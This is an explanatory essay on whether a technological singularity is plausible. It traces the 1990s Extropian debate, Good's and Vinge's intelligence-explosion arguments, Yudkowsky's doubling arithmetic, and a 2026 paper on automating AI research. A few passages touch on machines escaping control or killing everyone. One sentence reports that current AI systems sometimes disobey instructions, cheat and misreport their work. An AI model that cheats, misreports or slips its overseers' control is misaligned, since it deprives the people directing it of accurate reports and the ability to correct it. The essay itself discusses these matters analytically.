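# Are technological singularities plausible? The argument that technology cannot outgrow the people and institutions that make it

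## What a technological singularity is and how the 1990s debate began

A technological singularity is a hypothetical period in which greater-than-human intelligence causes change so fast or strange that earlier ways of predicting the future fail. In the most familiar version, engineers build a machine that is as good as they are at designing machines. That machine designs a better one, and the cycle soon produces a superintelligence, meaning any mind that far exceeds the best humans at nearly every intellectual task.

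Programmers, philosophers and science-fiction writers debated the idea of a singularity in the 1990s, especially on a mailing list for the Extropians, a futurist movement. The critics there objected to the idea that technology would outpace the people who make it, though few of them thought intelligent machines impossible. They argued that tools extend the people, firms and economies that build them, so the two grow together and neither can outgrow the other. The critics did not name this claim, which this report calls "the co-growth argument". Its strength depends on three questions that people in the 1990s could only guess at and that researchers have since begun to study with measurements: whether improvements get harder to find faster than the improvers get better, whether machines can take over the skills of their own developers, and how far institutions determine the speed at which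 an invention changes ordinary life.

### From von Neumann to Vinge

In the 1950s the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam recalled a conversation with his colleague John von Neumann about the ever faster progress of technology, which seemed to be heading for "some essential singularity in the history of the race", a point past which human life could not go on as before. Later readers mostly know the remark through Vernor Vinge, a mathematician in San Diego who also wrote science fiction. In *Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) observed that von Neumann seemed to mean ever more ordinary progress. Vinge thought the essence of the singularity was superhuman intelligence. Without it, he expected more technical riches than society could ever properly absorb. A critic can therefore accept von Neumann's version in full and still reject Vinge's.

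In *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*, the economist Robin Hanson dates Vinge's first talks on the subject to the 1980s. Vinge presented the 1993 essay that March at a symposium sponsored by NASA's Lewis Research Center and the Ohio Aerospace Institute, and the magazine *Whole Earth Review* printed a slightly changed version the following winter. He saw four possible routes to superhuman intelligence: computers that "wake up", large networks that do so together with their users, interfaces so close that person and machine count as one mind, and biological improvement of the brain. He expected one of them to succeed within thirty years, based on the trend in computer hardware, and said he would be surprised if it happened before 2005 or after 2030. His account of the runaway drew on the British statistician I. J. Good, who in the 1960s had coined the term "intelligence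 explosion" for what follows if machines that design machines keep designing better designers.

In mathematics a singularity is a point where a function is not well-behaved, such as x = 0 for 1/x, and physicists use the word for places where the equations of general relativity break down. Replying to critics in 1998, Vinge explained that he had meant something like a "prediction horizon", a place where a smooth, simple model fails and a more complicated description has to replace it. He said he was not claiming that anything becomes infinite, and he conceded that the false suggestion of infinity was probably the label's greatest weakness. He rather liked "the transcendence" as a substitute.

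By then Vinge had reduced his position to two claims. The first was that superhuman intelligence could plausibly arise if technical progress continued for another few years. The second was that, once it existed, progress would be qualitatively less understandable than past advances. These claims were much milder than his 1993 essay, in which he wrote of "an exponential runaway beyond any hope of control", although he admitted that his intuition still favoured the stronger view.

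### Several claims under one name

The word "singularity" remained loosely defined. Twirlip of Greymist (1996), a subscriber to the Extropians list, suggested in *Re: Extropian Form Letter* that it be treated as a poetic term, no more rigorous than "sunrise".

In 1998 the philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguished three claims about the singularity. *Verticality* is the claim that technical progress becomes extremely fast, so that its curve on a graph is almost vertical. *Superintelligence* is the claim that minds well beyond the human come into existence. *Unpredictability* is the claim that nobody can know beforehand what will follow the singularity. Vinge seemed to believe all three, but it was unclear whether all three belonged to the definition. If the first two came true but the outcome turned out to be foreseeable, Bostrom thought it would be a purely verbal question whether a singularity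 had taken place, though one worth settling so that people would stop misunderstanding one another. He doubted Unpredictability. It is a very strong claim, since it rules out even the possibility of knowledge, and anyone who accepted it would have no reason to try to steer events towards a good result. Vinge replied that he regarded Verticality as only a plausible side effect of creating superintelligence.

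Anders Sandberg, a Swedish researcher, had divided the subject differently, into three ideas. *Transcension* is the moment when people become something more than human and unknowable, by augmenting themselves or by uploading (copying their minds into computers). The *inflexion point* is where progress, following an S-shaped curve, passes its steepest stretch and begins to slow. The *prediction horizon*, or wall, is the date after which events become too weird to understand, and Vinge recognised it as part of what he had meant. The inflexion point seems out of place in this list because it forecasts a slowdown, but people on the lower half of an S-curve would have trouble telling it from the start of runaway progress.

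The prediction horizon can mean a point beyond which people cannot predict the future or, more strongly, one beyond which they cannot even imagine the possibilities. One subscriber wrote in *Re: The Singularity* in July 1998 that people in 1798 could not predict 1898, and people in 1898 could not predict 1998, yet nobody calls those centuries singularities. On this reading, the horizon that worried Vinge is the stronger kind.

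The co-growth argument challenges the claim about speed and the idea that a gap will open between machines and the people and institutions they leave behind, which neither list includes as a separate item. It has little bearing on unpredictability or transcension. Hanson (1998), in *Singularity - Clarifying Timing Claims*, also took timing to be the real point of difference, writing that most people would concede that enormous changes are possible over a billion years, whereas Vinge expected them within a few. But rapid change and a gap can occur separately. People might keep up with very fast change if they and their organisations acquire each new ability as it appears, and even slow change can leave some behind, as happened to farm horses when tractors gradually spread.

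Vinge (1998), in *Singularity*, distinguished between a hard takeoff, a soft takeoff and the case where nothing recognisable happens. In current usage, a hard takeoff takes days to months to pass from human-level machines to superintelligence, and a soft one takes years to decades. As of mid-September 1998, Vinge ranked a very hard takeoff, arising from networks of many small processors, first among the outcomes. He ranked no singularity second, because programmers never learn to manage complexity. Computer-aided human intelligence tied for third with "Metaman", the writer Gregory Stock's scenario in which people and machines merge into a global superorganism, probably with a very gentle takeoff. Vinge remembered an audience member at a 1982 artificial intelligence conference who figured that this last version had happened centuries ago. The joke comes close to the co-growth argument that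 if a society together with its tools is already superhuman, it has been improving itself for a long time without leaving its members behind.

Some later writers were wary of the word "singularity". Muehlhauser (2012) began a survey of the intelligence explosion by listing the popular associations of the word that he would not defend. Bostrom, in *Past developments and present capabilities*, the opening chapter of *Superintelligence*, dismissed the "miscellaneous notions" that people attach to the term.

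### Linear, exponential and hyperbolic growth

Linear growth adds the same amount every year. Exponential growth adds the same percentage every year, so the yearly gain rises with the total. Under hyperbolic growth, the percentage itself rises with the total. Each column below starts at 100 and gains about 1 in the first year.

| Year | Linear (adds 1 a year) | Exponential (adds 1% a year) | Hyperbolic (10,000 ÷ (100 − year)) |
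|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 50 | 150 | 164 | 200 |
| 75 | 175 | 211 | 400 |
| 90 | 190 | 245 | 1,000 |
| 99 | 199 | 268 | 10,000 |
| 100 | 200 | 270 | no value |

At year 20 the three curves stand at 120, 122 and 125, and an observer with rough data could not tell them apart. The exponential keeps doubling about every 70 years. The hyperbola takes 50 years to double the first time, 25 the second and 12.5 the third, so it doubles infinitely many times before year 100. At year 100 its formula divides by zero, which is a singularity in the strict mathematical sense. Vinge's "exponential runaway", taken literally, would never reach such a point.

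If X is a quantity and X′ its rate of increase, exponential growth obeys X′ = aX and hyperbolic growth obeys X′ = aX², where a is a constant. A small change in the equation can determine whether growth reaches infinity in finite time or merely gets very fast. Sandberg's survey of mathematical models of the singularity, in More and Vita-More's *The Transhumanist Reader* (2013), gives two examples that differ only by an exponent. If X′ = (1 + log X)X, X grows as a double exponential, which is very fast but finite at every date. If the logarithm is squared, X reaches infinity in finite time. No historical record of growth is precise enough to distinguish the two.

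Several researchers fitted a hyperbola to world population and claimed a good match, but Sandberg notes that the actual numbers have fallen below the curve since 1970. He sensibly concludes that where a growth model predicts infinity, the model has probably stopped applying and some factor it left out has taken over. He does not think this discredits the model, whose plausibility depends on how well it fits the past and present. The important question is therefore how far the world can follow the steep part of the curve before something else limits growth, not the date at which the curve reaches infinity.

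### Assemblers and the genie machine

The debate in the 1990s was about nanotechnology as well as artificial intelligence. In *Engines of Creation* (1986) the engineer Eric Drexler proposed the assembler, a molecular machine that would build products, and copies of itself, atom by atom. The idea depends mainly on the copying. One assembler would make a second, the two would make four, and after enough doublings there would be enough assemblers for jobs of any size. An early sceptical article in *Whole Earth Review*, *Nanotechnology Critique* (1990), likens Drexler's book to a manifesto and his followers to a cult.

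An assembler needs a design to follow, and Drexler looked to AI to supply it. He expected that some AI systems would eventually combine great technical ability with an understanding of human speech and wishes. He thought such a system, if given energy, materials and assemblers, might deserve the name "genie machine" because it would produce what a person asked for. Lyle Burkhead, Drexler's most persistent critic on the Extropians list, objected to this step. In *Re: Geniebusters*, Burkhead (1999) argued that Drexler's prospect was dizzying because it assumed AI would do all the designing for free, and that the talk of atoms was a distraction. Without free design, he argued, molecular manufacturing would be one more industry, which he compared to agribusiness.

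On the other side of the debate, Bostrom also linked superintelligence and nanotechnology. He believed that either would fairly soon lead to the other, since a superintelligence could work out nanotechnology quickly, and nanotechnology would make computers with more raw power than a brain possible. But he did not expect nanotechnology alone to cause a singularity, because designing complicated machines would still be very hard. Vinge agreed, and thought that with assemblers but no superintelligence, tools and design problems would grow so complex that overall progress would level off. Burkhead, Bostrom and Vinge thus all thought the outcome depended mainly on who or what does the designing.

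### The Extropians list and the symposium of 1998

*The Extropian Creed* (Goertzel, 2000) described the Extropians as transhumanist futurists centred in California. Transhumanists want to use technology to take people beyond their present biological limits. The Extropians also wanted every kind of technology as fast as possible, and wanted to be rid of governments. The philosopher Max More had co-founded their Extropy Institute. The objections raised on the list therefore came from enthusiasts, who mostly hoped for the same future but disagreed about how it would arrive.

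In *The Singularity and Nanotechnology*, a reply to a subscriber called John Clark dated 21 September 1996, Burkhead (1996) agreed that something momentous and unprecedented was imminent. But he objected to calling it a singularity, because he thought this meant assuming in advance that nobody could understand it. He proposed starting from the opposite hypothesis, that it belongs to the same web of causes as everything else. Clark had said that earlier inventions improved our tools while this one would improve us, and Burkhead asked what the difference was. Two months later, in *Transforming Ourselves*, Burkhead (1996) urged the list to count governments and corporations as machines too.

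By April 1999 Burkhead had set out his case against Drexler on a website, *Geniebusters*. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a young and ardent advocate of the singularity, called the site a straw man. In an earlier message under the same title, Burkhead (1999) replied that his home page quoted the position he was attacking, in bright red letters, and that Drexler had never backed off from it. In *Geniebusters*, Burkhead (1999) ranked his own standing last among the questions at issue, after the validity of his method and the truth of his conclusions.

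Gubrud described other pages on Burkhead's site in *drexler debunked and auschwitz too*, a notice on the website of the Foresight Institute, which Drexler had co-founded. According to Gubrud, those pages denied that the Nazi gas chambers existed, held up Nazi Germany as a model for transhumanism and promoted white-power racism. Gubrud also wrote that the technical argument made a number of interesting points but contained no calculations. Foresight's editor remarked that the critique had attracted little interest in well over a year. Burkhead's politics are repellent, but his reasoning about tools does not depend on them, so readers can judge it separately.

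Hanson had meanwhile organized a more orderly discussion. He complained that conversations about the singularity ranged so widely that they rarely examined any one topic critically. In August 1998, Hanson (1998) told the list in *Upcoming Vinge Singularity Discussion* that he had asked 34 people for comments of up to 1,500 words on Vinge's writings and that 13 had responded. He had invited Good, Drexler, the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky and the economists Brad De Long and Hal Varian, but none of these five was among the 13. Burkhead is not on the list of invitations. Vinge answered the comments one by one, and an open discussion followed on the Extropians list from 6 to 20 September. Vinge remarked that the most common doubt in earlier conversations had been whether anyone could build a mind equal to a human one. These commentators mostly didn't dispute that and instead challenged his claim that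 superhumans would be unknowable.

The results appeared that November in the movement's web magazine, *Extropy Online*. Chislenko (1998), one of the thirteen commentators, announced the publication by asking whether the world would reach infinite speed around 2030 or "just" accelerate past human comprehension, though Vinge's replies in the same issue had rejected the idea of infinite speed. Fifteen years later, More and Vita-More reprinted part of the exchange as a 23-page chapter, *A critical discussion of Vinge's singularity concept* (Brin, Broderick and colleagues, 2013), which includes eight of the thirteen commentators. Yudkowsky's comment is one of the five missing. Readers still have to go to the old web pages and list archives for those five comments and for everything Burkhead wrote.

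## The case for accelerating self-improvement

### Good's argument

The case for runaway self-improvement starts from the observation that designing machines is itself intellectual work. Good wrote in *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata* (1959) that once a machine was good enough, people could have it design an even better one. He said an "explosion" would then "clearly occur", machines would take over all the problems of science and technology, and nobody would need to work. He thought this could end in utopia or the extermination of the human race, and that the important thing was to give the machines the aim of serving people.

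Good developed the idea in talks in 1962 and 1963 and finished the text in May 1964, according to his own note, quoted in flyingpenguin's *Good 1964*. Later writers cite the version in the resulting paper, *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). Good opened it by claiming that human survival depended on building such a machine early, so he was recommending the project as well as predicting it. The argument has the following steps.

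1. An ultraintelligent machine is one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever.
2. Designing machines is one of those activities.
3. An ultraintelligent machine could therefore design even better machines.
4. Those machines could design better ones again, and so on.
5. An intelligence explosion would follow, and human intelligence would be far behind.

Good never stated that the process repeats, with the first AI creating a second, which creates a third. The philosopher Toby Ord (2026) points out in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that this claim is implicit in Good's argument.

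It is reasonable to expect repeated improvement. If people built the first ultraintelligent machine, that machine, as a better designer than they are, should be able to improve on their work by redesigning itself, and its successor should be able to do the same. But the premises don't specify how large the improvements are or how long each one takes. Suppose the first redesign adds 10 points on some scale of ability, the next 5, the next 2.5, and so on. The machines keep improving forever but never gain more than 20 points in total. Good wrote that the explosion would "unquestionably" follow, which was too strong. Much of the later work on his side gives reasons to expect the improvements to be large and quick.

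In 1962 Good remarked that a selfish machine might not want to replace itself with a much better one, and suggested letting it improve itself instead, for example by becoming larger. In his best-known line, he wrote that the ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. He thought it more likely than not that someone would build one before the end of the twentieth century, but nobody did.

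### What Vinge added

Vinge thought Good had captured the essence of the runaway, and he gave a reason to expect it to be fast. Animals adapt to problems, he wrote, but often no faster than natural selection works, because each variation has to be tried out in the world. People can imagine what would happen if they acted in a certain way, so they solve many problems thousands of times faster than evolution could. A machine that ran the same kind of mental simulation much faster would leave people as far behind as people have left the lower animals. This argument applies to problems that a mind can solve by simulation, and thinking faster helps much less when the mind has to wait for a real experiment.

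Vinge distinguished "weak superhumanity", a human-like mind that runs faster, from "strong superhumanity", a better kind of mind. He asked whether a dog's mind, running at very high speed through a thousand years of doggy living, would ever arrive at a human insight. He clearly thought it would not, and he based his guesses about the future on the strong kind. Yet his argument from faster simulation directly supports only the weak kind. To reach the strong kind, the fast minds would have to discover how to build better minds, and how quickly they could do that is in dispute.

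Vinge described four routes to superhuman intelligence, so his case does not depend on artificial intelligence alone. He thought that improving people with computers, which he called intelligence amplification, was very likely much easier than building pure AI, because evolution had already solved the hardest problems in developing a human mind. In 1993 he wrote that a person with a PhD and a good workstation could probably already get the top score on any written intelligence test. He proposed chess tournaments for teams of humans and computers, and he thought the internet was progressing faster than any other form of intelligence amplification. On this route, at least, tools extend the abilities of the people who use them, although Vinge worried that amplifying individuals would create "a rather sinister elite".

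*Paths to the Singularity* (Clemmensen, 1996) gives a timetable for this. Clemmensen expected the first superhuman entity to be a computer system working with one or more people. The people would set the goals, recognise patterns and make the decisions, using a display, a joystick and a microphone. Once the combination was modestly more creative at technical work than the cleverest human, it would take a few hours to rewrite its own software until it was making the best possible use of every computer on the internet. It would then buy a controlling interest in suitable companies and order machine tools and more computers, which he thought would take a planner of human ability between a few days and three weeks. After that it would build assemblers. As the timetable shows, the fastest scenarios depend on sellers selling and factories delivering almost as fast as the buyer can think.

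Vinge's most direct challenge to the co-growth argument is his claim that the kind of machine Good described would not be humankind's "tool", any more than people are the tools of "rabbits, robins, or chimpanzees". A hammer or a spreadsheet extends its user because the user decides what to do with it. If a machine does the deciding as well as the work, its owner may not become any more capable when the machine improves. Vinge argued this only by analogy, though, and the analogy is loose, since people design, own and power their machines and chimpanzees did none of this for human beings.

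He also thought that no government could prevent the singularity if it was possible, because every advance in automation brings such an economic, military or even artistic advantage that banning it would only ensure that someone else got it first.

Vinge openly discussed what could prove him wrong. In 1993 he allowed that brains might have up to ten billion times more computing power than the machines of the day. In that case hardware progress would level off in the early 2000s, because engineers could not automate the design work needed to continue it. In notes added in 2003, he decided he had missed the strongest objection, that people might have powerful enough hardware and still fail to organise it into a superhuman mind. He put this half-seriously as "Murphy's Counterpoint to Moore's Law". Moore's law is the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles roughly every two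 years, and the counterpoint is that the effectiveness of software grows only with the logarithm of the effectiveness of hardware. If so, each doubling of the hardware adds the same amount to what the software can do, so exponential progress in chips would produce only linear progress in ability, with no runaway.

### Yudkowsky's arithmetic

Yudkowsky (1996), in *Nanotechnology*, calculated how fast self-improvement would proceed, which neither Good nor Vinge did. The calculation, in a letter of November 1996, starts from the rule of thumb that computers double in power every eighteen months. Yudkowsky restated this as a doubling every eighteen *subjective* months, as the researchers experience them. For human researchers this makes no difference. But if the researchers are programs running on the computers they improve, each doubling of the hardware also doubles the speed at which they think,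 so they do the next eighteen months of work in half the time.

| Doubling | Researchers' speed during the work | Calendar months needed | Total months elapsed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 1× | 18 | 18 |
| 2nd | 2× | 9 | 27 |
| 3rd | 4× | 4.5 | 31.5 |
| 4th | 8× | 2.25 | 33.75 |
| 10th | 512× | 0.035 (about a day) | 35.96 |

The doubling times add up to 18 × (1 + ½ + ¼ + …) = 36 months, so computing power "goes to infinity" three years after computers match human researchers. This growth is hyperbolic, since the speed at each doubling equals 36 ÷ (36 − months elapsed). The three-year figure assumes that the researchers speed up only at each doubling. If they sped up continuously, the same assumptions would give about 26 months.

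Yudkowsky also gave a date, approximately 2025. He put the human brain at 10^17 operations per second and the computers of 1996 at 10^12, a 100,000-fold gap. Closing it takes between sixteen and seventeen doublings, or about twenty-five years, to which he added the three years of runaway. The blogger Papworth quotes another version of the argument, which uses a doubling time of two years and gives 2021.

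The calculation depends on two assumptions besides the one that researchers can run on computers. The first is that thinking is the only step that takes time. Suppose instead that twelve of the eighteen months went on building factories and running experiments that cannot be hurried. The doublings would then take 18, 15, 13.5 and 12.75 months, and would never take less than 12. Progress would be faster than before, but it would be exponential again. Even a fixed delay of one month per doubling would stop computing power from becoming infinite in a finite time. But computers that doubled in power every month would be about 4,000 times as powerful after a year, so a defender of the singularity could give up the claim of infinite power and keep nearly everything that matters.

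The other assumption is that each doubling is exactly as hard as the one before. If each took twice as much thought as the last, the extra difficulty would cancel the extra speed, and the interval would stay at eighteen months. Hanson's main criticism of Vinge was of this kind.

In the same letter, Yudkowsky called the arguments "actually totally implausible". He thought they were too optimistic because "a dish of bacteria doesn't outweigh the world in 4 days", as it would if it kept doubling. He also thought they were too pessimistic because the researchers in his example, unlike bacteria, can think and could presumably find better methods than waiting for the next chip.

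He later asked in *Sustained Strong Recursion* what would happen to Moore's law if the engineers at the chipmaker Intel had much slower or much faster computers. He guessed that the doubling time might move only from eighteen months to seventeen or nineteen, because computing power was not the engineers' main constraint. This is compatible with the 1996 calculation, in which the engineers themselves speed up. But his guess implies that giving people better computers does not speed up their work in proportion, so a fast runaway depends on machines replacing the engineers.

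### The seed AI

By Hanson's 1998 symposium, Yudkowsky had a version of the argument that did not depend on chip factories. He divided the singularity into two stages. In the first, which he thought might last a generation, technology makes people smarter and smarter people make better technology. The second begins when someone writes a "seed AI", a program that can understand and improve its own code. Each improvement makes the program better at improving itself, and this loop runs entirely in software. He thought the entire second stage could take a fraction of a second.

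Yudkowsky argued that the seed program could start far less capable than a human, which made the task look easier than the usual aim of programming a human-level mind. Programmers could also take shortcuts, he wrote, by borrowing from human DNA or watching brains develop. He said he would have given a 5 per cent chance of a singularity when the computer scientist Douglas Lenat ran EURISKO, an earlier program that revised its own problem-solving rules. EURISKO did not cause a singularity, and Yudkowsky's comment gave no calculation to show why a better program of this kind would.

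Moving the loop into software avoids the waiting, since a program can rewrite itself without ordering anything. It does not stop improvements from getting harder, a weakness Yudkowsky recognized. In *Re: Singularity: Human AI to superhuman*, a message to the Extropians list that September, Yudkowsky (1998) described his singularity as an instance of Vinge's with positive feedback added. If it was flawed because there were "no big wins in intelligence", he wrote, the flaw would probably apply to every version. In *New report*, which announced his later paper *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, he identified the key issue, which Good's premises leave open, as the returns on "cognitive reinvestment", or how much additional intelligence a mind gets by investing the intelligence it already has.

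In 1998 Yudkowsky was also sure that the outcome would be good. He reasoned that superintelligent minds would be better than people at working out what is truly good and at bringing it about, and he warned readers that he would side with the singularity over humanity if it came to a choice. He later completely abandoned his belief in a good outcome, but he still expected a hard takeoff. In a debate many years afterwards, he said he mainly expected the economy to keep growing at about 5 per cent a year until a machine abruptly killed everyone. This forecast is very hard to test in advance, because the economic figures would look ordinary until then.

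### Chislenko's giraffe and the forecasts

Alexander Chislenko, another of Hanson's commentators, distrusted arguments that start from a steep curve. He remembered working out with his son how soon the boy would be as big as a giraffe if he kept doubling his height every five years. He thought people naturally pay most attention to whichever quantity is about to peak, because it is always the hottest trend at the time. Forecasters first watched world population, then turned to energy consumption when population growth slowed, and to expansion into space when energy growth slowed too. By 1998 they had moved on to computer memory and speed. Each time, Chislenko wrote, all of world history looked like a preparation for the explosion of that quantity.

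He also doubted that faster computers would become intelligent without better design methods. If programmers could model a small insect today, he argued, a million times more memory and speed would give them "a lot of very fast insects".

Vinge agreed about the habit, and added that engineers do something similar when they use the big gains in logic chips to make up for poor progress in, say, batteries. But he thought computing was a special case, because the plausible connection between powerful computation and the creation of superhuman intelligence gives an objective reason to watch hardware in particular. This is a good answer to the giraffe example because it replaces an extrapolation with a cause, but it is weaker against the insect example, which casts doubt on that cause. The AI systems of 2026 owe much of their ability to enormous increases in computing power, which supports Vinge's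 view. They also owe a great deal to new training methods, so Chislenko was right that hardware would not be enough.

Vinge's own forecasts have had mixed results. In 1993 he forecast that a superhuman mind would be created within thirty years, a period that ended in March 2023. That had plainly not happened. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) reports that the best systems of 2023 could complete only those AI research tasks that take a human expert seconds. Vinge also made a weaker forecast, that people would have "the technological means to create superhuman intelligence" by then. Those means would have to include the software, which nobody had, although a defender could argue that the hardware was enough to count.

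His wider range, from 2005 to 2030, has four years left, and he still considered it reasonable in his notes of 2003. Yudkowsky's date has already passed without runaway self-improvement. According to Chan and colleagues, the best systems now complete AI research tasks that take experts hours or days. They also sometimes disobey instructions, cheat and misreport their work, and OpenAI's GPT-6 fails some debugging tasks that experienced researchers can finish. A mind superior to the best humans in general would still be a large step beyond these systems, but it is no longer absurd to expect one by 2030.

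### The case in September 2026

Chan and colleagues give the most careful recent statement of the case. The paper has 22 authors, including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who helped found modern neural-network research; Jakub Pachocki, the chief scientist of OpenAI; Jack Clark, a co-founder of its rival Anthropic; and Eric Horvitz, the chief scientific officer of Microsoft. Pachocki, Clark and Horvitz signed in a personal capacity, according to InfoCom's Greek news report *Ερευνητές ζητούν κρατικό έλεγχο πριν από μια πιθανή «έκρηξη νοημοσύνης»* (2026). Employees of AI companies have an interest in making their products sound momentous, but the paper calls for governments to supervise those companies more closely. GovAI's summary of 28 September, *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?*, lists a speed limit on the growth of capabilities among the measures to consider.

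The paper defines an intelligence explosion as a dramatic, AI-driven acceleration of AI progress that compresses years of advances into months or less. Like Yudkowsky in 1998, Chan and colleagues concentrate on software. Developers can use an improved system for further research almost immediately, whereas better hardware usually takes years of manufacturing and construction. The paper describes a feedback loop in which AI systems that get better and faster at research amount to a larger research workforce, which then produces better systems.

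They estimate that if AI systems matched expert researchers at running costs like today's, the computers available to a single leading developer could run the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers. Such companies now employ thousands. With full automation, even the current pace of efficiency gains would multiply this workforce a hundredfold within months or years, while the number of researchers in the United States took seven decades to grow that much. To show that numbers matter, they point out that AI progress would probably slow dramatically if there were a tenth as many researchers, or if they worked a tenth as fast. That seems right, but ten times as many researchers would not necessarily speed up progress to the same degree, since a company that loses most of its staff will presumably keep the rest working on its best ideas.

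The paper makes stronger claims about automation than about the explosion. It says AI systems are on track to do most, and possibly all, AI research and development within a few years. It also cites extrapolations, which it describes as tentative, that AI could carry out months-long research projects by mid-2028. Whether automation would then trigger an explosion depends on four obstacles, and the paper acknowledges large gaps in the evidence about them.

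Limited historical data suggest that a fully automated workforce would grow fast enough to outpace the rising difficulty of research. If that continued, and no other bottleneck appeared, the pace of progress would increase tenfold within about a year and a half. This estimate rests on simplified assumptions. The available data also suggest that software alone could not produce explosive progress if the computing power for experiments had to grow in proportion to that of the largest training runs, but nobody yet knows whether it does. Training data may also run short, although AI research has the advantage that a program can test a change to another program quickly, while a biologist has to wait for cells to grow.

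There is even less evidence on the other two obstacles. The first is that some tasks may resist automation. The paper cites a theoretical model in which sufficiently fast automation of both hardware and software research overcomes this, but it has no measurements of which tasks will resist. The second is that some steps take time, such as training runs that can last three months or more. The paper has no direct evidence on how much these steps would limit the pace, though it suggests that developers could keep improving an existing model instead of training a new one.

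Chan and colleagues also write that the productivity gains from automating AI research have not yet reached the threshold for an explosion, though newer systems are probably getting close. They conclude that there is "a coherent pathway" to an explosion, consistent with the evidence. This is a weaker claim than Good's "unquestionably", and easier to defend. They also concede that even a generally superhuman AI might not accelerate technology very much, because it takes time to run experiments, set up supply chains and comply with regulations.

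They also acknowledge that ordinary technologies feed back into their own production. Better computer chips run better tools for designing chips, and this has gone on for decades without causing runaway progress. They think this time may be different because AI would do more of the work. A design tool speeds up one part of an engineer's job and leaves the rest as slow as before. As AI systems take over more of the research from people, each improvement in software speeds up more of the work that leads to the next one.

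## The argument that tools grow along with their makers

A runaway of the kind Good described would need machines to take over the work of improving machines, so that progress no longer depended on people. Critics on the Extropians mailing list doubted that progress would become independent of people in this way. Burkhead supplied most of the argument, in posts of September 1996 and later on his *Geniebusters* site. Hanson and Damien Sullivan, both among the thirteen commentators of 1998, added a part about understanding. Their claims fit together as follows, though none of them wrote the argument out as a list.

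1. Tools are extensions of the people who use them. Machines, libraries, computers and companies all count as tools.
2. Better tools make their users more capable, and more capable users make better tools, so the two improve together.
3. People who take part in this progress can keep understanding it, because a mind capable of language and abstract thought can grasp minds abler than itself.
4. Every product needs design, skill, capital and a market, however small the parts that the factory handles.
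5. A machine that could make anything would have to do all the jobs in an industrial economy, so it would amount to such an economy.
6. A machine that made its own decisions would want something in return for its work.
7. New technology is therefore an adjustment within the existing economy, and no machine will leave people and their institutions behind.

The conclusion combines two claims, that the economy will survive and that machines will not outgrow the people in it. Burkhead argued mostly for the first. But an economy could keep its prices, factories and investors even if machines came to do nearly everything in it, so the second claim needs its own support.

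### Tools as a second body

In his post of 21 September 1996, Burkhead wrote that all the tools he could use made up his "body" in mechanical space. Some of them, such as exercise equipment, vitamins and drugs, improve the biological body. Universities, libraries, computers and the internet improve the mind. He expected to gain finer and finer access to his own cells over the coming decades, and he hoped to think more clearly too. He could see no point in this process at which improving tools would become a fundamentally new activity, improving people.

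Burkhead took his evidence that tools and their makers advance together from John Clark, the subscriber he was arguing with. Clark had written that Lucy, an early human relative of the species *Australopithecus afarensis*, walked upright and had a hand suited to precise gripping but a brain about as big as a chimpanzee's. The brain grew enormously afterwards, and Clark doubted it would have without the hand. Burkhead replied that hands and intelligence had evolved together and would continue to, so people should make better tools of all kinds and use them.

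The example only partly supports him. It suggests that a better instrument can lead to a better mind, but on Clark's account the hand came first and the brain caught up over a very long time, so the two did not advance together. A hand and a brain also belong to the same animal, while a computer can belong to someone other than the person using it. Burkhead's "we" covers both the firm that owns a machine and the worker who operates it, but if the firm buys a better machine and dismisses the operator, only the firm has become more capable.

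### Why things are not free now

Several people on the list expected molecular manufacturing to make goods free, or nearly so. Burkhead advised asking anyone who said this why things are not free now. Clark gave the example of water from a public fountain, which is too cheap to be worth charging for. Burkhead answered that the fountain is a small part of a system of pipes, tanks and reservoirs. New York City supplied water without meters for a long time, but when it ran into budget trouble in the 1960s, it had to weigh the cost of installing meters against that of continuing to give water away.

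Burkhead thought that everything costs something, just as everything that moves meets friction, and that building things from smaller parts would not change this. He blamed most economic friction on human inertia and stupidity, and he doubted that anyone could have artificial intelligence without artificial stupidity. Clark had said that silk is expensive because silkworms reproduce only in a very specific environment. Burkhead said the same was true of orange trees and would be true of diamond trees. If tiny machines could grow products from diamond-like materials, as termites build a mound, someone would still have to design and program the machines. Some designers would produce masterpieces and others cheap generic goods. He said factories would still need elaborate buildings, specialized equipment, biotechnologists with rare skills and investors who wanted their money back. He thought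 molecular manufacturing would "merely be an adjustment within the existing economy".

Hanson replied the same day that this seemed the simplest scenario to expect, and that anyone who expected something else should explain why. His one correction was that all prices are relative, so a forecaster should say which price will become much smaller than which other price, rather than that a price will be effectively zero.

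Hanson's correction also limits what Burkhead's question can show. Farming in rich countries once employed most workers and now employs a few in every hundred, though food never became free. Similarly, if design became cheap compared with everything else, designers might have no work even though goods would still have prices.

### The genie machine as an economy

Burkhead's most original argument was that machines like Drexler's genie machine, which was supposed to make whatever its owner asked for, already exist and are the size of countries. "In a genie machine", he wrote, "there are a hundred million jobs that need to be done." The American economy could produce just about everything Americans wanted, including the few things they imported, such as video recorders. Japan could make practically anything too, but he thought it was about the smallest country that could, and that a country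 as small as Taiwan or Norway could not have a complex enough economy.

He did not say how he arrived at that number, and he confused the scale of an economy with its complexity. A country employs thousands of bakers because it has many people to feed, but a machine would need to learn baking only once. The number of different jobs is a better measure of what the machine would have to know. That number is far below a hundred million but still very large, and Drexler's phrase had made the whole range of industrial skill sound like a property of one device.

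In 1999 a subscriber named Billy Brown accepted Burkhead's main thesis but called this comparison too simple to predict anything (*Geniebusters*, Brown 1999). Burkhead (1999), replying under the same title, agreed that a nanosystem might make anything within some domain, perhaps a large one. But he argued that the sudden breakthrough Drexler described needed a system that could make anything at all, including copies of itself, and he asked for a structured proof that a less general system would be enough.

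Brown then suggested that a fabricator working in a sealed environment would be about as complex as one automated factory. Burkhead replied that another factory would have made the sealed environment, a contractor would have put up the building, and other firms would have made the contractor's machines, so there was no escaping "the whole ecology of factories". This is a good reason to think that the first fabricator would be a product of the existing economy, but a weaker reason to think that the hundredth would be, if each one could make most of the parts for the next.

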